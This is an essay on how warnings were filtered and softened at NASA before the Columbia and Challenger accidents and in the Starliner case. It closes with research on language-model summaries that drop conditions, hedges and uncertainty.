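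That Thursday a NASA liaison thanked Strategic Command for its quick response and asked it to confirm future requests through official channels, so that unvetted problems would not "spin the community up". The debris team considered adding a slide about the need for pictures to its briefing, then decided against it. When Schomburg asked some of the team's Boeing analysts why they wanted pictures, they compared the strike to being hit by a large cooler moving at 500 miles an hour. They asked why they were working so hard if managers already believed the damage was minor, and he replied that they were new and would learn from the exercise.

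### From the briefing to the minutes

The debris team briefed McCormack at 7:00 a.m. on Friday, January 24. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. An hour later, McCormack summarized the findings for the Mission Management Team from memory or notes, without the slides. These are the versions that people heard or read, starting with an e-mail to the crew the night before:

| Version | Damage | Uncertainty |
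|---|---|---|
| E-mail to the crew, January 23, 11:13 p.m. | "No concern" for carbon or tiles | None |
| Debris team's briefing, 7:00 a.m. | Tile damage, but no threat to safe flight in the cases completed | The point of impact; the use of Crater far outside its data; one unfinished case |
| McCormack's summary, 8:00 a.m. | Possibly significant tile damage, but no burn-through | "A lot of uncertainty" about size, place and angle; one unfinished case |
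| Ham's restatement | Tile repairs after landing | None |
| Mission Evaluation Room log, 8:59 a.m. | Tile repairs likely; "appears to be no safety of flight issue" | Only the word "appears" |
| Official minutes | No mention of the strike | None |

McCormack told the managers that the analysis was incomplete and that the engineers saw no danger to the flight "here yet." But he called Crater the "official evaluation tool" without mentioning how far the foam lay outside its test data, or that its first result had been a hole deeper than the tile was thick. Managers who heard only that the foam's size and angle were uncertain could assume that the engineers had a reliable method and were waiting for better inputs.

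Ham then asked whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage and only a tile replacement. McCormack said, "Right." He added that the foam could have hit the carbon, where the engineers expected coating damage at worst, and that the tile damage could be significant. Ham asked what he meant, and he said the orbiter could have lost an entire tile. She asked, "It would be a turnaround issue only?" and he agreed again. The remaining doubt disappeared in these exchanges because Ham restated a provisional finding as a maintenance issue and McCormack agreed.

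Schomburg then said he thought the flight was safe, but people listening by telephone could not hear him. Ham repeated his view for them, saying there was no burn-through and "no safety of flight kind of issue". She asked for questions and got none. According to the board, nobody at the meeting asked a technical question about the analysis or requested a written version.

The board's findings state that the briefings did not address damage to the carbon panels and that no manager asked about it, but the board's own transcript shows that McCormack addressed it in one sentence. That sentence may have done more harm than silence, because it made an uneasy judgment based on ice tests sound as solid as the other results.

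The managers had also heard the conclusion before the evidence. Early in the same meeting, Engelauf reported that Mission Control had told the crew there were "no concerns". Flight director Steve Stich had written to the commander and pilot the night before, mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He told them the matter was otherwise "not even worth mentioning" and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". The debris team presented its findings about eight hours after he wrote. The crew got the most confident version of the assessment, with no indication that the engineers studying the wing had wanted to photograph it.

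### The slide on test data

Edward Tufte, who had criticized Thiokol's O-ring charts, also analyzed one of the debris team's slides, and the board printed his critique in its report. The slide's title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", meant that Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces of foam. A busy reader could take it to mean that the tiles had a margin of safety.

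Tufte counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide. In one line the word described how far Crater had overestimated penetration of the tile coating. Elsewhere it described damage that could destroy the orbiter, and the difference between the flight and the test database. An engineer who had done the work might distinguish these meanings, but a manager could not tell from the word how large any of these quantities was.

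The most important fact was in a subordinate bullet at the very bottom of the slide, which gave the volume of the foam ramp as 1,920 cubic inches and that of the test piece as 3. Readers had to divide the two numbers to learn that the foam was 640 times larger. If the numbers had been at the top, readers would have had a reason to distrust everything below them.

It is harder to show that the slide caused the decision. Its title reflected what the engineers had concluded over the weekend, when they discounted Crater's prediction as conservative. A better slide might have stated the same mistaken conclusion more clearly. The engineers also stressed the uncertainties aloud when they briefed McCormack, and the Mission Management Team never saw the slides. Ham had canceled the request for pictures two days before the briefing.

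Engelauf made a related point about the whole flight, though he did not discuss the slides. In SpaceRef's *Transcript of NASA Press Conference* (2003), he said that NASA had noticed the foam and done the analysis, but "we got the wrong answer". That is fair for the tiles and carbon, but the engineers had asked for pictures because they knew their answer might be wrong.

Tufte's criticism applies most strongly between the two Friday meetings, when McCormack had to summarize a long technical briefing in a few spoken sentences within the hour. The slide had a reassuring title he could repeat, and it made the 640-fold difference easy to leave out.

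### The last week

One case, a strike near the left landing gear door, was still unfinished on Friday, and Boeing completed it over the weekend. The engineers assumed a gouge about 30 inches long and 7 inches wide and predicted damage to the door but no burn-through. Rocha accepted the result after speaking with Boeing's analysts. On Sunday he wrote to his managers that there was no danger to re-entry or landing.

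In the same e-mail, he complained that Ham had been left thinking on Friday that all the work was done. McCormack corrected this on Monday, but by then he could report that the remaining case had also come out well. Ham asked whether it was a turnaround issue, and McCormack said, "Yeah, possibly."

An engineering manager at Johnson asked Rocha and several colleagues that day whether they agreed with the conclusion, and all of them did. A manager who asked only about the conclusion would have found no dissent, even though most of the structural engineers at Johnson still wanted pictures. They had given up trying to show that the need was mandatory.

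Two landing gear specialists, Carlisle Campbell at Johnson and Robert Daugherty at Langley Research Center in Virginia, were still worried that heat might get into the wheel well and flatten two tires. The Mission Management Team had not asked for a study, so Campbell and Daugherty arranged to use a simulator after hours, when astronauts were not training in it. On Tuesday Daugherty asked whether people were just "crossing their fingers and hoping for the best".

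The simulations suggested that a crew could survive a landing with two flat tires, although such a landing would be very serious. Daugherty sent his favorable results to a wide group at Johnson that included Rocha, but shared the worst case only with his own managers and a few engineers. The board criticized this and the decision not to tell the Mission Management Team. The engineers had filtered their own warning without a manager telling them to.

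The Defense Department offered to help again, and on January 29 Card discussed the offer with William Readdy, the head of space flight at Headquarters. Readdy accepted on the condition that the pictures not interfere with other work. He gave them a low priority because the Mission Management Team had found no safety issue, a conclusion engineers had reached without pictures. The military did not take any.

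At the last management meeting (January 31 according to the board, January 30 according to Spaceflight Now), the strike came up only in connection with the next launch. Ham wanted any crew film of the tank flown to the analysts as soon as Columbia landed. Astronaut David Brown had filmed the tank on the first day and sent down 35 seconds of the video. The board concluded that he had more footage, which might have shown the missing foam, but nobody had asked him for it.

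Columbia broke up on the morning of February 1. The controller at the mechanical systems console was among the first people in Mission Control to see signs of the burning wing. On January 22, someone at that console had tried to watch the video of the strike, but the computer did not have the right software.

### Ham's account

Ham spoke publicly about the flight for the first time on July 22, 2003. She said the Mission Management Team had never turned down a request for pictures, because nobody had raised one at its meetings. She had heard in a telephone call about a possible request and had tried to find out who was asking and what they wanted to see, so that the right people could plan the pictures together. She checked with United Space Alliance, the shuttle engineering office and the Mission Evaluation Room. "I couldn't find any requests," she said, "so we did not pursue that."

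According to SpaceRef, Ham also said that she would not have been reluctant to ask for outside help. She learned only weeks after the accident who had wanted the pictures. Some of them had attended the management meetings but not spoken up, apparently because they did not feel comfortable doing so.

The transcripts support her account of the meetings. Spaceflight Now, citing unnamed sources, also reported that lower-level managers had mostly derailed the requests before they reached her. But according to the board's later account, Austin told her about the calls to the military, and she ended them. If the notes the board obtained are accurate, she also had reasons besides the missing requester for not wanting pictures.

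Her search for an owner was not unreasonable in itself, because a picture is more useful if analysts say which part of the wing they need to see. But she knew a team was studying the debris, because she had said so when she opened the discussion on January 21. One call to Rocha or Madera would have given her the name. The board concluded that managers had asked who wanted the pictures instead of whether the pictures were worth having.

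Ham defended the number of meetings by noting that two similar science missions in 1998 had held five and seven, and that the team could gather within two hours if necessary. She said she had trusted the specialists on the analysis, and they had told her on January 24 that there would be no burn-through. She did not remember saying that nothing could be done, but confirmed from the tape that she had. She thought she had been reflecting aloud that shuttles carried no kit for repairing tiles or carbon panels.

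### What a rescue would have needed

After the accident, the board asked NASA to test that assumption. The agency studied what it could have done if it had learned about the hole during the flight. In its scenario, managers would have asked for pictures by January 18. The pictures would have been inconclusive, so two days later an astronaut would have gone outside and found the damage, which NASA thought would have been easy.

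The crew would then have rested and slept more to save supplies. The canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the cabin would have run out first, on the morning of February 15. The shuttle Atlantis was already at Kennedy with its engines installed, due to launch on March 1. Ground crews working around the clock could have had it ready by February 10 without skipping any necessary test. Four astronauts would have flown it to Columbia, and Columbia's crew would have crossed over in spacesuits.

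That left five days for the launch. The board called the plan "challenging but feasible", provided the preparations and countdown went without a problem. NASA would also have had to risk four more people on a launch whose tank might shed foam in the same way.

The alternative was to repair the wing. Astronauts would have stuffed the hole with metal tools and scraps of titanium, held in place by a bag of water that would freeze in space. They would have flown a gentler re-entry and bailed out before landing. NASA could not verify that the patch would last and rated this option "high risk". Rocha's team had looked for a gentler re-entry path during the flight and found none that would substantially reduce the heating around the strike.

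Ham was therefore right that Columbia had no proper means of repair, but managers treated the damage as something they could not act on before anyone had checked whether a rescue was possible. The study does not show that the crew would have survived. Its rescue plan depended on managers being certain of the damage before January 22, the seventh day of the flight. Rocha sent his request late in the afternoon of January 21, which left almost no time for pictures and a spacewalk. Page had asked on January 17, early enough to meet NASA's schedule, but Hale did not call the military until the morning of January 22.

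## What the Columbia investigation concluded, and NASA since 2003

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked beyond the foam and the managers who stopped the requests for pictures, and concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It thought many investigations went wrong by stopping at the part that broke and the person closest to the failure. They fix the part, replace or retrain the person, and leave everyone believing that the problem is solved.

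Sally Ride, who served on both investigations, spoke of "echoes" of Challenger. Investigators in both cases began by asking why NASA had kept flying with known damage and why managers had judged the risk acceptable at the decisive moment, despite their engineers' concerns. To answer these questions, the Columbia board drew on Diane Vaughan's theory and put "normalization of deviance" in a section heading, which made her term part of an official finding.

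The board placed the turning point for both the O-rings and the foam at the first decision to accept the damage and fly. It compared the experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger departures from the design.

The board also looked beyond NASA to the White House and Congress, which had accepted an ambitious program and then kept its budget tight. NASA responded by running an experimental vehicle like a business, moving work to contractors and cutting safety staff. The board insisted that this did not excuse individuals, but it had trouble combining blame for the system with blame for the people in it. It explained the managers' choices by the system they worked in, then wrote that they "demonstrated little concern for mission safety". The meeting transcripts fit a less damning description, in which the managers cared about safety but were too sure that nothing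 threatened it.

### Safety staff who agreed

No safety representative took part in the 1986 Thiokol teleconference, because nobody thought to invite one. In 2003, safety staff attended the meetings of the debris team, the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team, but according to the board they "simply listened and concurred".

The board traced this silence to money and overlapping jobs. The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's centers, so the people who were supposed to check the program depended on it for their funding. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, had warned about this arrangement in 1990, and NASA had not changed it. At Johnson, one division chief held four roles across the center, the program and Headquarters. Before each launch he ran a safety review for Headquarters that covered his own activities. Safety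 staff could approve the program's analysis or argue against it in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information.

Their records did not help much either. The shuttle had 4,222 items rated Criticality 1 or 1R, and 3,233 of them flew under waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. The problem-reporting database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them in-flight anomalies. When managers gave a strike a milder label, they did not have to solve the problem before the next launch, and the strike stayed out of the data that someone would have needed to notice a trend.

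### The same operations in both accidents

The records of both accidents contain all seven ways of filtering a warning. These are some of the best-documented instances:

| Filtering operation | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No readiness review for the next flight covered the erosion on STS-2 | The readiness review for Columbia's last flight did not cover the foam loss on STS-112 |
| Compression | A 26-chart briefing on flight 51-C became a single entry at Level I | A 40-minute briefing on the wing became a three-minute item for the Mission Management Team |
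| Reclassification | Marshall reported deeper nozzle erosion as "within experience base" | Managers called foam damage a "turnaround issue" |
| Closure | Marshall's tracking staff closed the erosion problem while engineers were still looking for a fix | The orbiter project closed the STS-7 anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles |
| Removal of the dissenter | Four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers | Linda Ham asked four people whether anyone needed pictures, none of them on the debris team |
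| Reversal of the burden of proof | Engineers had to show that the joint would fail | Engineers had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures that could reveal the danger |
| Routing rules | Lawrence Mulloy kept Thiokol's objection at Level III | The problem database accepted only strikes that managers had labeled anomalies |

The two accidents were less alike than the table makes them look. Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, and their managers overruled them. If anyone had passed that one sentence to Arnold Aldrich, he could have acted on it. Columbia's engineers never reached a recommendation, because managers refused them the data they needed. By January 24 they had found no threat to safe flight in the cases they had completed, so even a perfect summary of their conclusion would have been reassuring. The managers needed to hear how little the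 engineers knew, and that the engineers had asked for a way to find out more.

The decisions were also made differently. The Challenger teleconference about the cold involved 34 people, lasted one evening and followed the habits of a readiness review. News of the Columbia foam strike spread through several NASA centers over days, and the debris team alone was sometimes larger than the teleconference. The board admired the engineers' initiative but thought the loose process they worked in had done harm.

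It nevertheless advised that in unprecedented situations, "flexibility and democratic process should take priority over bureaucratic response". This would have helped Roger Boisjoly, who had no vote when Thiokol's managers reversed the company's position. It would have helped Rodney Rocha less, because his team could already discuss the strike freely but lacked a manager with a duty to answer its request. The board considered the team's lack of a connection to the Mission Management Team the most compelling reason for the poor communication.

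Booster engineers left years of increasingly worried memos, but the board found no similar series about the foam. This supports the idea that NASA had come to see foam strikes as normal. It also makes it harder to argue that managers ignored warnings before Columbia's last flight, since engineers had written few strong ones.

### Proving that a shuttle is safe

The board wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof" and asked readers to imagine a manager saying, "Prove to me that Columbia has not been harmed." That demand would have led NASA to get the pictures, because nobody could have proved the shuttle was unharmed without them.

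Requiring proof of safety is too strict as a general rule. No shuttle with thousands of waivers could have been proved safe, so NASA would never have launched one. More practically, the board pointed out that the engineers did have one piece of evidence, which was that both the cold at Challenger's launch and the size of the foam strike on Columbia were outside NASA's previous experience. Managers demanded numbers and gave this evidence little weight, although it meant that data from earlier flights and tests might not apply.

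A rule that treats anything outside the experience base as dangerous until someone shows otherwise would probably have delayed Challenger's launch and led NASA to photograph Columbia. But it protects only against sudden departures from past experience. If the experience base grows after every safe landing, damage can increase a little at a time without breaking the rule, as O-ring erosion did in 1985. Managers would also need a damage limit that stays the same after each safe landing.

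### What hindsight adds

The board knew that the danger looked clearer in hindsight, so it tried to reconstruct how each foam strike had appeared at the time. It found the same mixed signals that Vaughan had described for the O-rings, on a vehicle that had many anomalies on every mission. The board rejected Richard Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette because a player knows that death may be imminent, while NASA's managers did not think it was.

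To explain why the foam and O-rings escaped attention, the board contrasted them with problems that had stopped the shuttle. NASA had suspended launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracks in a metal ball in the propellant lines, because these problems had a clear connection to losing a mission. Managers were therefore willing to accept delays for safety. But a clear connection to disaster cannot be the whole explanation, because the booster joint had carried the most serious rating, Criticality 1, since 1982. Managers accepted the joint because they thought a disastrous leak was unlikely, so their estimate of the odds mattered at least as much as the rating.

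The Rogers Commission's documents show that NASA first rated the joint Criticality 1R and later raised it to Criticality 1. The board reported the reverse order and used the supposed demotion as evidence that official classifications had become milder over time. The wording in the readiness reviews did become milder, but the formal rating became more severe.

NASA had accepted thousands of other departures from its requirements, and most never caused an accident. Someone reading the waivers in 2002 would have had to pick out the dangerous ones without knowing which part would fail next. The board cited the sociologist Barry Turner, who had studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that each had a long history of missed or misread warnings. But Turner, like the board, had started with disasters, so a researcher would also have to count the accepted problems that caused no accident to find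 out how well such a history predicts one.

This limits how confidently anyone could have used the pattern in how NASA handled the two problems to predict the accidents. It does not weaken the account of that handling, which rests on records made before the accidents.

### Separating safety from the schedule

The board thought the shuttle program held too many kinds of authority, because the same managers controlled the budget, schedule, technical requirements and waivers. The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded directly by Headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. This authority would set technical standards, have sole power to waive them, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

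The authority would also "decide what is and is not an anomalous event". Had it existed after STS-112, it would have decided whether the foam loss was an anomaly, instead of the program's own board, and it would have had no launch date to meet. But it would still have depended on engineers for its information, and might have accepted the same reasons for flying.

The model came from the Navy, where the people who owned the safety requirements for submarines and reactors did not run the programs that had to meet them. Leaders of the naval reactor program also asked for minority opinions, and if nobody offered one, management had to examine the question critically itself. NASA had an anonymous reporting system, but the board's interviews showed that employees still had difficulty getting dissenting views up the hierarchy. The board wanted leaders in mission meetings to argue the other side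 when everyone agreed. When Ham asked for questions on January 24, nobody asked any, which under the Navy's approach would have been a reason to keep looking.

The board's evidence that these arrangements prevent accidents was suggestive at best. The Navy had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, but a reactor is not a rocket. A closer comparison was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checked Air Force launches. The board credited its work with a failure rate of 2.9 percent for expendable rockets, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The two groups may have flown different rockets with different budgets, so the independent checks need not explain the whole gap. And the shuttle, for all its faults, had lost two of 113 flights by then, or

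2 / 113 ≈ 1.8 percent,

which was better than either. The case for an independent authority rests more securely on what happened inside NASA, where managers responsible for the schedule repeatedly decided whether a problem was serious enough to interrupt it.

### The return to flight

An outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, assessed how NASA made the changes the board wanted before the next launch. Seven of its members also gave their views on the agency's management in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They called the improvements "real, and often significant" but believed that the habits behind the accident had survived. In their view, NASA had concentrated on the 15 recommendations it had to meet before flying and had missed chances to deal with its culture.

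Managers on the Mission Management Team now practiced on simulated missions. The seven members heard the argument "We've seen this before" in more than one of these exercises. The program also decided not to pursue possible ice damage to two doors on the orbiter's underside, officially because of "flight history". Ice had hit the area all around the doors but had never done critical damage there. Managers had made the same argument about foam.

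NASA had been encouraging everyone to speak up and had opened many of its processes to more people. The members thought rank and strength of personality still often decided the outcome: "More people were talking, but not many more were listening." Ralph Roe, whose office had seen no requirement for pictures of Columbia, had since joined the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which conducted independent technical reviews. He formally asked the program to pause its work on new computer models so that reviewers could evaluate them. The program ignored the request, though the center and others later did limited reviews.

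He had reason to ask. Early calculations from those models indicated that the carbon panels on the wings could survive impacts of up to 1,500 foot-pounds. Nobody had verified the tools that produced this figure, but NASA turned it into a requirement and modified the external tanks to meet it. Tests on real panels then showed that they could not reliably withstand impacts anywhere near that large. The debris team had made a similar mistake with the Crater formula in 2003.

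Engineers divided the debris impact the orbiter could withstand by the impact they expected. A ratio of 1.0 meant that the orbiter would barely survive, and the program normally wanted about 1.4. In February 2005, almost all of the ratios were below 1.0, so the program could not certify the orbiter against debris in the usual way. The low ratios did not mean that a strike would probably destroy the shuttle, because engineers had combined the worst assumptions about both the debris and the orbiter, which everyone agreed were unlikely to coincide.

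The program responded partly by changing the names. It replaced its "Design Certification Review" with a "Design Verification Review". When engineers could not certify the orbiter to withstand impacts as large as the new debris requirement allowed, someone proposed permanently waiving that requirement for the tank. After the proposal caused controversy, the program considered an "exception" instead, to avoid a waiver. The tank project had already planned to list its unfinished certification work in a "Verification Limitations Document" for the same reason. Crippen and colleagues gave the project credit for recording the gaps at all, but a manager who judged the risk by counting waivers would have missed them.

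The members also objected to slides being used in place of engineering reports, a practice the board had criticized two years earlier. When they asked for data, they often received a presentation without the supporting documents. In one risk document, the program admitted that it had "no quantitative means" to show that a change to the tank had reduced foam loss, and it gave "Acceptable Risk" as its reason for accepting the remaining risk.

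Schedule pressure had returned too. NASA set more than a dozen launch dates for the next flight, STS-114, many of them only a few months away. Engineers chose solutions they could finish quickly and later said they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for more than two years.

NASA did address one danger before launch, which was ice that could fall from the liquid oxygen line on the tank. Engineers knew about the ice, but program managers had not treated it as potentially critical debris. NASA's new administrator intervened personally during a technical review, and the launch moved to July so that workers could install a heater. The seven members thought the shuttle might otherwise have flown with a known risk that nobody had acknowledged. The fix depended on one official asking the right question, which suggests that the ordinary process would have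 left the danger in place.

The members called their observations "not a set of conclusions" and admitted that they had the advantage of hindsight. They also objected that NASA had promised to carry out the board's recommendations before checking whether spending the same money elsewhere would have reduced the risk more.

Discovery lifted off on STS-114 on July 26, 2005, after the members had written their observations. NASA had fixed the bipod ramp, the source of the foam that struck Columbia, and some officials had already described the whole tank as the "safest ever" or even "fixed". During the launch, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank and missed the orbiter. After the foam loss on STS-112, NASA had launched the next shuttle before explaining the problem. This time it suspended shuttle flights, and the next one did not launch until July 2006. NASA still did not fully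 control the foam.

### Starliner

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and began paying companies to carry its astronauts. On June 5, 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took off on its first crewed test flight, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. Thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station, and the capsule lost some of its ability to maneuver before the crew regained control and docked. NASA kept Starliner at the station for months while engineers studied the problem, then brought it back without a crew in September. The astronauts came home in another company's capsule in March 2025.

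NASA chartered an independent team to investigate the Starliner flight and released the team's report on February 19, 2026. NASA's accompanying announcement described a combination of hardware failures, gaps in testing and certification, "leadership missteps, and cultural breakdowns". The agency acknowledged that its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. It also classified the flight as a Type A mishap, about a year and a half after the capsule landed. Michigan Public (2026) reported that this was the same category as Challenger and Columbia, although nobody was hurt.

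Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that the most troubling failure in the Starliner incident was one of "decision making and leadership" rather than hardware. WLRN (2026) reported that investigators found that trust between NASA and Boeing had eroded and that leadership was "overly risk-tolerant". According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026), the first of three root causes was NASA's hands-off management of Boeing. The Columbia board had worried that a similar dependence on contractors left NASA less able to judge their work for itself.

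Isaacman's letter to employees, published by NASASpaceflight (2026), contains the closest parallel with the shuttle. Three of Starliner's thrusters had failed on an earlier, uncrewed test flight in 2022. Isaacman wrote that earlier investigations of Starliner's problems had often stopped before finding the root cause, or had accepted an "unexplained anomaly". NASA had closed the issue of the gouges in Atlantis's wing in much the same way in 1992.

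NASA's announcement does not use the term "normalization of deviance", and the findings it summarizes only partly match Vaughan's theory. Flying again after an unexplained failure fits the theory well, but "overly risk-tolerant" is less clear. It could describe people who have stopped seeing a risk, as in her theory, or leaders who saw the risk and accepted too much of it. Showing people the danger again would address the first problem, while the second requires someone with the authority to refuse.

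Boeing said it had made substantial technical progress and "driven significant cultural changes" since the Starliner flight. When NASA released the report, investigators still did not know the root cause of the thruster failures. Isaacman said NASA would not put another crew on Starliner until it understood and corrected the technical causes. NASA never enforced that condition for the O-rings before the Challenger accident or for the foam before the Columbia accident.

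## AI summaries in the chain of reports

At every review level of the shuttle program, a person decided what to cut. Organizations can now give that job to a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text. Software engineers already use tools that do this, and often no person reads the summaries. An AI agent, a language model that carries out a long task step by step, eventually produces more text than it can take in at once. According to *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Codex then automatically write a summary, drop most of the earlier history and continue from the summary.

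Most experiments on AI summaries have used scientific papers, radiology reports, news articles and public opinions rather than engineering warnings. The results are relevant because scientists and radiologists, like engineers, choose their words to match the strength of their evidence. However, the experiments did not include the pressure of meeting a launch date.

### Facts that drop out

Language models rarely contradict the text they summarize. *SciZoom* (2026) compared summaries of scientific papers at several lengths and found contradictions at most 0.4 percent of the time. Two researchers checked 223 model-written statements against 50 papers and found at least some support for each one. However, checking a summary's statements for errors does not reveal what the summary left out.

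Whether an AI summary includes a fact depends partly on where the fact appears in the source. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of a long text, and worst when it was in the middle. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) traced where models found the evidence for their summaries, and every base model tested underused the middle. The reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one of the datasets, so the middle contained material worth reporting. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the bias, but it made the models' evidence and citations worse.

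People also overlook information because of where it appears in a document, as the line at the bottom of the Columbia debris team's slide showed. But if every level of an organization used the same model, they would all tend to miss information in the same places, and an extra review would add little protection.

Summaries become less predictable as they get shorter. *Not too long do read* (2025) studied extremely short summaries of scientific papers, closer in length to an entry on a Level I chart than to a normal abstract. Their length varied so much that the paper recommended having people check every one. With that much variation, some summaries may not have room for a caveat that others would include.

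### Lost conditions

A summary can keep a finding but omit the conditions under which it was true. In 1984, Thiokol reported that a ring with 0.095 inch of rubber missing had held a seal in the laboratory. The shorter version, "eroded O-rings seal," is easier to remember, but it turns a test result into a general rule.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broader if the model dropped a limit on whom it applied to, moved a past result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

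In one abstract, researchers concluded that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the conclusion.

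Telling a model to be accurate often made the problem worse. These are the shares of summaries of 100 medical abstracts in which a model broadened a narrower conclusion:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 percent | 61 percent |
| DeepSeek | 29 percent | 67 percent |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 percent | 73 percent |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 percent | 8 percent |

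Peters and Chin-Yee suggested that the instruction might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They tried only one such wording, so a different one might have helped.

They also compared three of the models with the experts who summarize medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts set a high standard because they were specialists writing for other specialists and had little reason to exaggerate. Marshall's managers were also specialists, but they had more reason to exaggerate because they were presenting their own hardware for approval.

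Peters and Chin-Yee also used a strict standard. They counted changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" as an overgeneralization, and they did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The percentages therefore include some changes that would not mislead readers.

In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggested that models may have learned to overgeneralize from human authors, who do it too. Peters added that the people who rate answers during a model's training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that two leading models interpreted general statements more broadly than the writers may have intended, so a model may already misjudge a claim's scope when it reads the source.

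### From "may" to "is"

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related problem, the loss of expressed uncertainty. In one example, a radiologist listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest scan. Qwen3 8B, a small model, dropped the uncertainty in its paraphrase and attributed the feature to the disease.

To measure such changes, they had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare each original with its rewritten version without being told which was which. They checked its ratings against those of 129 people on 240 of the pairs. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average person's. People often disagreed about how certain a sentence sounded, so the percentages are approximate.

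When five models paraphrased single scientific findings, they changed the expressed certainty in 37.5 to 64 percent of cases. Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. When asked to rewrite the findings in the style of *The New York Times*, two models changed the certainty in about 75 percent of cases. People who wrote news stories about the same findings changed it in 24 percent of cases, although they worked under different conditions. Style instructions also matter for engineering reports, because a manager who asks for a confident executive summary is asking for a different style.

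Belem and colleagues then ran the news task on larger or newer versions of three of the models:

| Models compared | Any change in certainty | Claim made more certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 | 44 and 46 percent | 23 and 15 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 and 56 percent | 50 and 32 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75 and 70 percent | 49 and 50 percent |

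The stronger GPT and Claude models exaggerated less often. GPT-5.4 still changed the certainty of almost half the findings, but it weakened them about twice as often as it strengthened them. Weakening a warning could be dangerous in a safety report. John Miller and Leon Ray called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable," and a summary that called it "potentially problematic" would have understated their objection.

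Models preserved certainty better in whole documents than in single sentences. In rewrites and summaries of 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the claims that Belem and colleagues could match to the original, and they increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. For radiology reports, they changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 percent of matched claims. The researchers checked these whole-document results against human readers less thoroughly than the single-sentence results.

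Recommendations conflict on a model's "temperature," the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of zero made distortions of certainty more common. The two groups used different models and measured different things, so both may be right, but an organization could not rely on the setting to protect its caveats.

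Careful instructions helped more consistently. When Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and preserve the original certainty, the share of distorted news rewrites fell from 64 to 42 percent. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly balance, so the average over many reports could look unbiased even though a large share of the individual reports were wrong.

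AI summaries may be especially likely to lose doubts that people express aloud. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal expressions of uncertainty sometimes increased, but not enough to make up for the loss. When Don McCormack told Columbia's managers that engineers saw no danger "here yet," he used the kind of hedge that such a summary might drop.

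An alarmed tone may not help either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jackson and colleagues in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or a user sounded anxious. The models were answering people, not summarizing reports, but Robert Ebeling's "HELP!" memo described a severe risk and sounded anxious.

### Summaries of summaries

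An error that looks minor in one summary may grow as later summaries build on it. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 rewrites, using six older models. A text's difficulty could barely change in one rewrite and still change a great deal over the whole chain. Texts drifted less when the models had to rephrase them without changing the meaning than when they could continue them or take inspiration from them. A test of a single summary therefore does not show how the model will perform in a chain.

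In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of facts by having small models translate short documents into another language and back 100 times. One article began with a lorry driver fined because his load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round of translation through Thai, a bus had been fined instead, and by the hundredth, a small car was receiving compensation after colliding with a rock. Facts also disappeared steadily when the models only rephrased 30 news articles in English. But no organization sends a report through 100 rewrites, and small models are much weaker than the best ones.

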